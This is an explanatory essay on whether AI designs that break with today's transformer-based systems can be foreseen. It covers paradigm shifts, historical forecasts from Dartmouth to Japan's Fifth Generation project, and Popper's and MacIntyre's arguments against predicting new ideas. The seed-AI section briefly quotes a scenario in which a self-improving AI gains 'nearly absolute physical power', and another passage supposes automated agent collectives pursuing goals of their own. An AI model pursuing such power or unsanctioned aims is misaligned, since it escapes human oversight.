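# Anticipating AI designs that lie outside current ways of thinking

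## What counts as a radically different AI design?

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems of 2026 share one broad design. Developers train a very large neural network on human writing, images and other data, refine it by rewarding good performance on tasks, and connect it to software that lets it search the web, run programs and operate a computer. Later systems might not follow this design, although most forecasts about future AI, and much of the work on making it safe, assume that they roughly will. Researchers have changed their basic approach to AI several times since the 1950s, and some expect it to change again. Those who study AI designs outside current ways of thinking try to work out what anyone can know beforehand about systems that break with the present design, including systems whose central idea nobody has thought of yet. They draw on the history of technology, the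 philosophy of science, probability theory and forecasting.

*Design* here means how an AI system works as a whole: its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), how it learns, the hardware it runs on, and how its parts or copies work together. Whether a new design is radically different depends on how it compares with today's designs.

### The current design

A neural network is a program containing many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which set how strongly its simple processing units influence one another. Its rules come from training rather than from programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the science for policymakers, describes how training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, until successive layers respond to increasingly abstract patterns. In an image model, the first layers may detect edges and deeper layers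 may detect faces.

Most leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière (2025), in *Transformers*, breaks its central mechanism, self-attention, into two steps. First, the network computes three lists of numbers for each token (a query, a key and a value) and compares each token's query with the other tokens' keys to score how relevant they are. It then mixes the values in proportion to those scores, so that the representation of "bank" can absorb information from "river" forty words earlier. Earlier recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and had to compress everything they had read into a single memory state, so they handled long passages poorly. Transformers also suit graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once, because they can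 process all the tokens of a training text in parallel.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level, describes what developers do with such a network, starting with pretraining. The network reads a huge body of human-made text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In natural logarithms, that is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training changes the weights to lower the average penalty. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

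Several rounds of further training follow. Some use worked examples of the behaviour the developers want, while others use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of fully open models, shows how elaborate this stage has become. For the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, the developers used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. They then merged the specialists' weights into one model and tuned it on selected examples.

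According to Genewein and colleagues, later training has over the last year begun to match and overtake pretraining in the computing power it uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still calls pretraining "often" the most demanding stage, which may reflect a wider range of developers. If Genewein and colleagues are right about frontier systems, describing these systems as predictors of human text already leaves out about half of their training.

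After training, the model's parameters stay mostly fixed, so it does not learn from a conversation in any lasting way. Its performance during use depends on extra computation, chiefly long written chains of reasoning and searches through several sampled answers. It also depends on material that surrounding software fetches and on tools such as code interpreters. Developers added these pieces in only about four years, so "the current design" is a snapshot. In the chronology of *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022, heavy computation during use arrived from 2024 onward, and by mid-2026 developers judged their flagship models mainly on long tasks that the models carry out as agents.

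### Where designs can differ

A system can differ from this pattern in just one respect and follow it in all others. Most of the possible differences fall within six layers.

| Layer | Current design | One possible departure |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer, with tokens attending to earlier tokens | A network that carries a compressed running memory |
| Learning method | Prediction of human-made data, then reinforcement | Reinforcement learning from the start |
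| Learning in use | Parameters mostly fixed after training | Lasting learning from every interaction |
| Hardware | Digital graphics processors and similar chips | Analog chips, or chips that imitate spiking neurons |
| Organisation | One model, or a few copies under a controlling program | Large markets of specialised agents |
| Conceived role | Assistant or agent | A bounded service, a tool, or a collective with aims of its own |

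The layers depend on one another. Transformers became dominant partly because they suited the available chips, so different hardware could favour a different architecture.

The last row differs from the others because a role is a way of thinking about a system, but it still has consequences, since engineers build what they can picture. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed picturing advanced AI as a large collection of bounded services rather than a single general agent pursuing long-term aims. Critics replied that well-integrated services would become agent-like anyway, or that one integrated agent would outperform the collection. Both sides could have had the same neural networks in mind. Genewein and colleagues also consider the possibility that many AI agents could form a "group agent", such as a fully automated corporation, whose goals and picture of the world differ from those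 of any member. Someone who examined each model in such a corporation separately could find nothing new in any of them and miss the new system they form together.

### Extensions and paradigm shifts

Some changes would extend the current AI design, while others would replace it. Genewein and colleagues call a change an *evolution* of the current paradigm when a very large and active research community already works on it with frontier-scale models. Examples include near-unlimited context, working memory and continual learning. The researchers report fairly broad agreement that the current design needs such additions to reach human-level general intelligence. A *paradigm shift* is more dramatic, such as a completely novel architecture or training procedure. Their candidates include analog computing, spiking neurons, pretraining by reinforcement learning, and explicit world models, which represent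 how an environment responds to actions. They consider true shifts nearly impossible to predict.

This criterion depends on how many researchers pursue an idea, which reveals little about how the idea works. Continual learning would end the separation between training and use, one of the most basic features of the current design, yet it counts as an evolution because many people pursue it. If the same people took up analog computing next year, it would be reclassified as an evolution even though the technique hadn't changed.

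Some examples also appear in both categories, as paradigm shifts and as evolutions of the current paradigm. The study lists world models as both a possible shift and a research direction within the current paradigm's evolution, though perhaps the word "explicit" is meant to mark the difference. It classes Mamba, an architecture that does without the transformer's compute-intensive attention, as an evolution. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) classes new architectures, world models and search at the time of use as paradigm shifts, although Genewein and colleagues consider such search already standard.

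*Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) divides AI's history into broader paradigms. It is a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, which organises long-range thinking among American computing researchers. It lists the earlier paradigms as symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning, and dates the present one, deep neural networks, to about fifteen years ago. By this division, transformers replaced recurrent networks within a single paradigm, whereas the DeepMind account treats the transformer as part of what defines the paradigm. A forecast in 2015 that the next ten years would bring no paradigm shift would therefore have been right by the white paper's standard and arguably wrong by DeepMind's.

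Jensen and colleagues name six candidates for the next paradigm: neuro-symbolic, neuromorphic, embodied, multi-agent, human-centered and quantum AI. These differ in what they change. Neuromorphic AI changes the hardware. Multi-agent AI can run on ordinary language models and changes how they are organised, so Genewein and colleagues treat it as a separate route from paradigm shifts. Human-centered AI changes AI's role from replacing human thought to being a socially capable partner in it. The white paper requires a paradigm to be bounded enough to exclude some research, a requirement that is sensible but hard to meet. For example, it cites language models that call on symbolic tools as a current neuro-symbolic effort, and any chatbot that writes and runs a program to do its arithmetic fits that description.

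Developers can also replace a design a few layers at a time. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses Kimi Delta Attention in three of every four layers. Full attention keeps a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the text. Kimi Delta Attention instead keeps a state of fixed size. For each token, it looks up what the state already holds under that token's key, compares this with the new value, and writes in only the difference, while old information fades. This is similar to the recurrent memory that transformers displaced. The developers chose it over a similar fixed-memory method for ordinary engineering reasons, including a gain in mathematics of about two to six percentage points in tests on smaller models.

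The same mixture has reached the largest scale. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026, has 93 layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of them use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention. There is no obvious answer to whether K3 is a transformer, so it makes more sense to name the level of the design and the principle at stake. Here, a paradigm shift means a change to a design that rests on different basic principles, however many people are working on it. K3 changes the architecture considerably but keeps the rest of the pattern, so it is better described as an extension. A system that never stopped learning would be a shift in how AI learns, even if it were built entirely from transformers.

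### Three grades of novelty

When anticipating new AI designs, how far a design is from what people already know matters more than how much it would change. Neuro-symbolic AI is a new combination of known parts. Neural networks store knowledge across vast numbers of weights, while symbolic programs reason by explicit rules. Researchers understand each fairly well but, as Jensen and colleagues explain, lack a general way to translate between the two. Neuromorphic computing is a known but neglected idea. Engineers have built hardware that imitates neurons for decades, but research remains sparse and the field has few standard methods or benchmarks.

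Other designs need a concept that nobody has. No one can give a current example, because describing it would supply the concept, so the example has to come from the past. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. No computer can run it exactly, and Genewein and colleagues treat it as the theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence. It is defined as the agent that earns the largest expected reward on average over all *computable* environments. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined "computable" precisely in 1936. An engineer in 1930 could have combined every known part and read every forgotten paper and still been unable to write down that definition, because the engineer's conceptual frame, the set of concepts available for describing possible systems, did not include computability.

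Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, drew a related distinction for creative thought. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she names three forms of creativity: combinational, exploratory and transformational. Her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), explains the last two through "conceptual spaces", structured styles of thought that people pick up from their culture. A chess player who finds a good new move is exploring a space whose rules already allowed it. Transformation changes the rules, which makes possible thoughts that "were literally inconceivable" before (Boden, quoted in *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*, 2024).

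Her scheme fits AI designs imperfectly. Exploration corresponds best to extending the current design, and a neglected idea is new only to the person who takes it up, not to history. Transformation is the relevant category here, and the AI researcher Alan Bundy challenged it in a comment on the National Humanities Center essay. In his rugby example, a team that finds a clever tactic explores the game, and the board that rewrites the rules transforms it. But the board is also exploring a wider space of possible rules, guided by safety and spectators' enjoyment, so transforming the game is a form of exploration at a higher level. By the same reasoning, every possible piece of AI software already belongs to the space of all computer programs, and none is inconceivable in an absolute sense.

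Bundy's point is sound, but it helps a forecaster less than it seems to. He grants that the wider space sometimes has to be constructed first, and calls this the tough part. The design that matters is somewhere in the set of all programs, but knowing this gives nobody a way to pick it out. His point does imply that "inconceivable" is always relative to a frame at a given date. It also implies that an *unconceived* design, one nobody has yet thought of, need not involve any missing concept. It may be a combination of familiar parts that no one has tried.

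### Whether, when, what and how

We can ask four things about a future design: whether it will come, when, what it will be able to do, and how it will work. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting as predicting the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. Invention, timing and performance match the first three questions. The definition doesn't separately list how the technology works, though "characteristics", read loosely, could cover some of it.

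The answers to the four questions differ widely in how well they are supported. On whether the current paradigm will give way, Jensen and colleagues point to three earlier ones that did, which is limited but real evidence. On when, Genewein and colleagues say only that shifts will probably come once improvements to the current design hit a ceiling, and no one has put a firm date on that. They also guess at what a new design might do, such as learn from less data or use less energy, and these guesses could be right whatever the mechanism. On how a new design might work, they list candidates that already have names and describe the exercise as speculation. Jensen and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they consulted AI experts. They write that discussions of the future often identify desirable "ends", while the "means" of reaching them come up far less often and are harder to identify.

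An AI design's mechanism, likelihood and abilities are separate things to forecast. Even if nobody can describe how the next design will work, it may still be possible to say something about how likely it is or what it will be able to do. Similarly, a confident forecast of what AI will do in 2035 is not, by itself, evidence about which design will do it.

Some forecasts do address mechanism, but they tend to be about whether a known design will survive. On the forecasting website Metaculus (2024), forecasters at one reading gave a 98% chance that transformers will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. A market on the prediction site Manifold, *Is attention all you need?*, follows a wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush on nearly the same proposition, and at one reading it stood at 64%. The readings may come from different dates,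 so the gap between them proves little. The wager is about a "Transformer-like" model, and much depends on what counts as one, now that three quarters of Kimi K3's layers no longer use full attention. Even a clear "no" to either question would not tell us what the successor looks like.

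## How well did earlier researchers foresee the AI designs that followed?

Researchers have been making forecasts about AI for more than seventy years, and enough time has passed to check many of them. They often described the abilities of today's systems well but were much worse at predicting dates. Several of the most confident and best-funded researchers expected the wrong design.

### Symbols and rules

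McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, a plan for a summer workshop. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. They thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than the capacity of computers. Their seven topics also included networks of artificial neurons, which two of the four proposers had already worked on. The basic idea behind today's systems was therefore part of the field from the start, but over the next two decades researchers put most of their effort into programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

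Herbert Simon and Allen Newell led much of that work. They made four predictions for the next ten years in a speech of November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) and reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020): a computer would become world chess champion, a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the full wording of the last prediction, which also allowed "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", so its success is arguable. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue won largely by searching through possible moves under explicit rules, as Simon and Newell would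 have expected, but chess turned out to be a poor guide to language and vision.

Newell and Simon (1976) later turned their approach into an explicit claim about design. They defined a physical symbol system as one that contains physical patterns called symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. They hypothesized that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. The word "necessary" makes the claim bold, because it means that any generally intelligent system will prove, on analysis, to be a symbol system.

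They granted that the hypothesis could be false, and a transformer is a hard case for it. A transformer runs on a digital computer and its tokens are symbols, but nobody wrote the rules that connect them, and most of its computation is arithmetic on long lists of numbers. A defender can stretch the definition to cover this, but then engineers can no longer use it to decide what to build. The symbolic researchers correctly predicted that machines would come to do these things, but they were wrong by decades about when and mostly wrong about how.

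### Japan's Fifth Generation

JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) describes the computers a Japanese committee wanted for the 1990s. They would converse in everyday language, understand speech and images, interpret vague requests, translate, and write programs from a description in ordinary words. The committee planned to finish prototypes in 1990. Its description is close to a specification for a chatbot of the 2020s.

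The Fifth Generation project was just as definite about its design. Its institute, ICOT, proposed in *Aim of the Project* that the core of future computing would be "logical inference using knowledgebases". It adopted logic programming, in which a program consists of logical statements and the computer runs it by looking for a proof. The project even measured speed in logical inferences per second. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, written in the mid-1980s, reports targets of 30,000 for an early machine and eventually a billion for a parallel one. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

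Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had believed in the approach, judged that ICOT had reached its technological goals and shown that logic programming was practical, but had not conclusively shown that it was superior. He thought this was partly because people had developed applications in an artificial setting rather than out of need. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) blames Japanese companies, which refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products, but praises the project's emphasis on parallel computing.

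Parallel computing did become essential to AI, but it was hard to combine with the method the project had chosen. Prolog, the project's original language, can go back and try another rule when one fails. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), when the researchers combined logic programming with parallelism, they moved to languages with "committed choice", which run only the first rule whose test succeeds. The committee had described the right abilities about thirty years early and correctly expected parallel hardware, but it was wrong about what would run on that hardware.

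### Seed AI and Bostrom's routes

In the 2000s a small group outside mainstream AI research expected a program that would rewrite itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, called it a "seed AI". People would write an initial program that could understand its own code and repeatedly improve it. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, quote his default scenario, in which the first self-modifying AI to surpass humans would have "nearly absolute physical power" at least within its reach. They also report that he now considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

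Seed AI was conceived as a mind made of readable code. Trained networks instead consist mainly of weights, which neither their makers nor the networks themselves can edit with much understanding. AI systems also gained broad abilities well before any of them could redesign itself. The predicted mechanism was clearly wrong, but the larger claim about runaway improvement remains open, because AI systems now write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors, and this may create the feedback loop in a different way.

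In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, detailed emulation of a human brain, biological enhancement of people, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He thought AI was the most likely to reach it first, and he expected learning to be central to the AI's design. Burden and colleagues point out that he deliberately defined superintelligence without specifying how it would be implemented.

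AI has so far made by far the most progress of the five routes, which counts in Bostrom's favour. But "artificial intelligence" covers nearly every design in this comparison. Within it, he discussed seed AI, imitating evolution and borrowing from the brain, but did not single out a large network that first learns to predict human writing. He avoided firm dates. Burden and colleagues date the deep learning revolution from 2012, two years before his book came out, so deep learning was already in use while he was finishing it.

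### Forecasts that came close

Alan Turing foresaw the role of learning in AI better than most of his successors did. Turing (1950) suggested that programming a child's mind and educating it would be easier than programming an adult's. Rewards and punishments would make the machine more or less likely to repeat its earlier behaviour. He thought the machine would also need instruction through language, because the amount of information a pupil can receive through rewards and punishments alone cannot exceed their number. Today's developers face the same limit, which is one reason they train models on a vast amount of text before using reinforcement. Turing also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

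He was less successful at predicting scale. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage to converse competently with a person by text. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 10¹³ binary digits even at four per parameter, roughly ten thousand times his figure. No one has shown that conversation requires so much storage, but early researchers generally thought that the computers of their day were nearly sufficient.

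The mathematician Claude Shannon, another of the Dartmouth proposers, supplied the training objective. For *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he had people guess a text one letter at a time. From their guesses, he estimated that the uncertainty of English is between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the previous hundred letters are known. This uncertainty is the average pretraining penalty that an ideal predictor would incur, apart from the unit and the use of letters instead of tokens. However, Shannon was measuring English and did not propose that a machine could become intelligent by learning to predict it.

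Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, came much closer to proposing that. In 2006 he set up a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, arguing that compressing text well requires understanding it. The link to prediction is exact, because a compressor that assigns probability *p* to the next symbol can store it in about −log₂ *p* bits. Hutter had the right objective, but his contest was for small programs. The rules count the decompression program towards the total size and restrict the computer it runs on, so a network with hundreds of gigabytes of weights cannot win by compressing a file of one gigabyte or less.

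The statistician Irving John Good gave the fullest description of the whole machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, completed in 1964, he thought that an ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". It would work in parallel on a huge scale, learn from positive and negative reinforcement, and handle ordinary language with ease. It would also be able to use a conventional computer and a large information-retrieval system, much as today's models use tools. But he thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

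The roboticist Hans Moravec did better on timing by forecasting hardware instead of ideas. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that a computer would need about ten trillion calculations a second to match the brain, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2030. Computers reached that speed sooner, and AI with broad abilities appeared in the 2020s. Moravec later expected robots to progress through abilities like those of a lizard, a mouse and a monkey before they reached a human's, but language models did not go through those stages.

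In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that planning should take "prosaic" AI seriously, meaning human-level systems that scale up ordinary machine learning without any new insight into how intelligence works. He suggested that large neural networks with added memory and attention, trained by imitation and reinforcement, might be enough. Of the descriptions in this section of how AI might work, his has held up best. But he claimed only that such AI was possible and that people could already prepare for it, which is easier to get right than a prediction.

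Eric Drexler's 2019 picture of AI as a collection of services, rather than one agent, has a more mixed record. He expected many separate AI tools for research and engineering to speed up AI development, without a single self-improving agent at the centre, and much of AI development now looks like that. He also expected general ability to come from many specialised systems. Instead, companies trained single general models, sold many services built on them, and then gave those models longer and more independent tasks. Current products still fit his description of AI as services well, but each year they fit less well with his expectation that those services would be bounded.

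### What a forecaster could have known in 2010

Someone trying in 2010 to describe the language models of the 2020s could have found most of the parts in print. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had trained a neural network to predict the next word in 2003. Google's translation software had used more than 1.8 trillion tokens of text in 2005, as Alexander Wissner-Gross noted in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016). Rajat Raina and colleagues had shown in 2009 that graphics processors could train some deep networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. Geoffrey Hinton and others had trained networks on unlabelled data before refining them for a task. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had built a system that learned from rewards given by a person, and programs routinely called other programs.

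Self-attention was still missing in 2010. Researchers added an attention mechanism to translation networks in 2014, and the transformer followed in 2017. Jürgen Schmidhuber had published a mathematically related idea in the early 1990s, but at that time nothing distinguished his work from hundreds of other neglected papers. A forecaster in 2010 would probably have chosen a recurrent network, which was the wrong architecture, but would still have predicted much of the rest correctly.

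More importantly, nobody yet knew that a large enough next-word predictor also learns translation, arithmetic and some programming, and can attempt a new task from a few examples in its input. Developers learned this around 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. Earlier researchers could not have settled the question by reading, and they lacked the computing power to run the experiment. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The fastest supercomputer of late 2010 performed about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ a second, so it would have had to run continuously for nearly four years.

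The forecaster would also have needed a reason to choose these parts over their rivals. Many researchers in 2010 preferred probabilistic models, support vector machines (a method that sorts data by finding the best boundary between classes) or hand-built models of the mind. Suppose the forecaster had to get eight things right: the objective, the data, the type of network, attention, the chips, pretraining, human feedback and tools. If the forecaster had a 70% chance of getting each one right, and the eight were independent, the chance of getting the whole design right would be 0.7⁸, or about 6%. The design combined known and neglected parts. Nothing in it was inconceivable in the way that computability was in 1930, but it was hard to know which combination would work.

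### Why known ideas waited

Wissner-Gross thought that data explained the delay between the publication of an algorithm and the advance that used it. For six well-known advances, he measured how long each came after the publication of its main algorithm and after the release of its main dataset.

| Advance | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---:|---:|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
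| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson at *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognising objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind playing Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The averages match his "about eighteen years" and "less than three". Leaving out any single case barely changes them, but the choice of cases is a serious problem. All six are famous successes, so the list could not include a dataset that lay unused for fifteen years. Teams also collect data for a task they are already working on, as Google did for translation, which guarantees a short delay whatever the true bottleneck was. The table also has no column for hardware.

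Language models are a fair test of the pattern because they came later. GPT-3 appeared three years after the transformer but about nine years after large public archives of web pages became available, which reverses the pattern. If the key algorithm is instead Bengio's word predictor of 2003, the delay is 17 years and the pattern returns. The result therefore depends heavily on which earlier algorithm is treated as the key one. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* uses a better method for image recognition. It fits a statistical model to about a hundred systems and estimates how much algorithms, computing power and data each contributed. The paper still describes the general balance among them as "relatively poorly understood".

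Wissner-Gross also predicted that existing algorithms and hardware might, within a few years, let machines write long compositions, complete standardised exams or even pass the Turing test, given the right training data for each. The abilities came quickly, but the crucial architecture appeared a year after he wrote, and the data that mattered most was general text from the web, not a special collection for each task.

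In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. The method for training them was known by the 1980s, but they need enormous numbers of simple multiplications, which ordinary processors of the time did slowly. Graphics processors, built for video games, happened to do them well. In 2012 a Google team trained a network of about a billion connections on 16,000 processor cores, and a year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of similar size on three machines with graphics processors. Japan's Fifth Generation engineers had tried to give their favoured idea a similar advantage by building machines for it, but they had picked the wrong idea, and cheap general-purpose machines kept improving.

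Habits and careers add to the effect of hardware. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science to the procedure that trains neural networks. Scientists repeatedly make the small change to their current framework that most reduces unexplained facts and awkward calculations, so they can settle on a framework that any small change would make worse, even though a very different one would be better. Scientists' training, notation, peer review and funding all make it harder to switch. The argument's weakness is that usually nobody can show that the better framework exists. Neural networks are a rare case in which someone did, after most of the field had spent years working on other things, but many other neglected ideas stayed neglected because they didn't work.

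Jensen and colleagues add that a dominant paradigm keeps researchers busy using it, and that its limitations tend to show only later. Governments did fund neural networks through the lean decades. Jensen and colleagues say this was because funders deliberately supported a range of alternatives, not because the networks' success was easy to foresee.

### The arrival of reasoning models

The most recent surprise involved hardly any new concepts. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method for training a similar model, with rewards based mainly on automatic checks of its final answers to mathematics and programming problems. One version learned to go back and check its own steps even though DeepSeek gave it no worked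 examples of such reasoning during this training.

Anyone who followed the field closely could have described this method in advance. In 2022, researchers showed that models do better when they write out intermediate steps, and others trained models on their own successful reasoning. The size and speed of the gain were harder to foresee. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed so that they could not be solved by memorisation. In December 2024, its o3 model scored 76%, and 88% with far more computation. Chollet, a prominent sceptic about language models, called the jump surprising and said that people would have to revise their intuitions about AI.

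Progress in mathematics was similarly surprising. When Epoch AI released its FrontierMath problems in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of them, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest ones to remain beyond AI for several years. Six weeks later OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. The comparison somewhat overstates o3's success, because Tao was talking about the hardest problems and many of the others were easier, and the version that OpenAI later released scored only about 10% in Epoch's own test. Even so, people had badly underestimated what an extension of the current design could do, although they knew roughly how it would work.

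### Allowing for hindsight

Turing, Shannon and Good seem prophetic partly because later readers can pick out the sentences that proved right. In the same paper as the child machine, Turing took telepathy seriously as an objection to machine intelligence, calling the argument "quite a strong one". He also considered building a complete system of logic into the child machine, and did not rule it out. Good thought that artificial neurons might communicate through tiny radio transmitters, with the strength of a connection set by how accurately the two neurons were tuned to each other. He based his neural machine on a theory of groups of brain cells that today's designs do not use. Both men offered a range of ideas, and some were bound to be nearly right.

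Failed forecasts are harder to find. In 1974 the analyst Frederic Withington described a fifth generation of computers, expected from 1982, that would use magnetic-bubble and holographic memory. When Gaines found this forecast ten years later, ordinary semiconductors had already beaten bubble memory. Gaines attributed part of the error to Withington's reliance on IBM's earlier pattern of launching a new family of machines for each generation. After the third generation, IBM began upgrading the old family instead. Few people remember the prediction now, though in 1974 it was probably no less reasonable than Good's had been ten years earlier.

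A fairer test would choose forecasters by their standing at the time. Newell and Simon made their 1976 claim in their lecture for the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and the Fifth Generation committee had government and industry backing. Both got the design wrong. But this test is biased too, because people also remember spectacular failures, and these two have served as warnings for decades. Studies of the accuracy of technology forecasts in general avoid some of this bias by collecting predictions before checking the outcomes. For AI designs, the record is still a handful of famous cases. They show that respected experts can be confidently wrong about how future AI systems would work, but there are too few of them to show how often this happens.

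## Can anyone predict an idea that nobody has had yet?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that it is logically impossible to predict an idea that nobody has had yet. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he used this argument against "historicism", his name for theories such as Marx's that claim to have found the laws of history and to predict its next stages from them. If he was right, AI forecasters have a problem that better data will not solve, because AI depends on new ideas. How serious the problem is depends on what his argument rules out.

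### Popper's argument

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets the argument out in five steps:

1. What people come to know has a strong effect on history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
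5. So the historicists are attempting something that cannot be done.

McDonough illustrates the difficulty of predicting new ideas with Thomas Malthus, who compared population growth with the food supply and expected mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control, and his forecast would hold only if they never learned it.

The argument rests mainly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper found this claim convincing in itself, since nobody can know today what people will first learn tomorrow. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what it would be and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

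Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He offered one separately, published in full in *The Open Universe* (1982), which concludes that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Suppose a computer will finish a research problem on Friday, and on Monday someone asks it what its answer will be. To reply by scientific methods, it has to work out the answer. If that takes until Friday, the prediction comes too late. If it takes only until Monday, there is no later discovery left to predict. Popper extended the argument to whole societies, because scientists who share their results are in effect one large predictor.

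The proof covers only a predictor's *own* results. An engineer who has seen an AI company's unreleased design can predict quite well what outside researchers will discover next year. Some future designs will therefore surprise the public even though insiders could have predicted them, but nobody has inside knowledge of a design that no one has thought of yet.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a more vivid version in *After Virtue* (1981), crediting the example to Popper. Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. To predict an invention you have to say what it is, and that amounts to inventing it. MacIntyre concluded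 that the notion of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent. *Secular Stories Part 3*, in The North American Anglican, explains that he was attacking officials and managers whose authority depends on claiming to predict society, and that conceptual innovation was one of his four reasons for thinking they can't.

He restricted the argument to *radically* new concepts because of cases like human flight, which people imagined long before anyone achieved it. Anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas, so he did not count the flying machine as radically new. The restriction is reasonable but hard to apply, because a wheel could also be a combination of familiar things, such as a rolling log fixed under a sledge.

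For AI, the restriction makes Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments lead to different conclusions. Most of the parts of today's language models were in print by 2010, so MacIntyre's argument does not show that nobody could have described such a system. Popper's argument still applies, because nobody could *know* before the experiments of about 2020 that a large enough next-word predictor would acquire such broad abilities. But people can guess what they do not know, sometimes with good reason, so Popper's argument does not rule out a forecast that something has a 30% chance.

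McDonough connects Popper's view with his indeterminism, the belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, which runs by fixed rules. MacIntyre's argument doesn't depend on indeterminism. He imagined fully determinate computers that simulate human behaviour, and argued that they could not predict radical innovation any more than people can. An AI system that could fully describe its successor's central idea would already have had the idea.

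MacIntyre also gave a much weaker argument from mathematics. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in a sufficiently rich system, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no program could pick out even *some* of the unproved statements that mathematicians will prove within ten years. This does not follow, because Church ruled out only a procedure that always works, not a program that is often right. Mathematicians often make such judgements informally, with mixed success. For example, many computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a basic logic problem cannot be solved much faster than by exhaustive search. In October 2026 an AI system from OpenAI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers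 had been able to state the question precisely for more than twenty years, and many of their results depended on the wrong answer.

### Criticisms and defences

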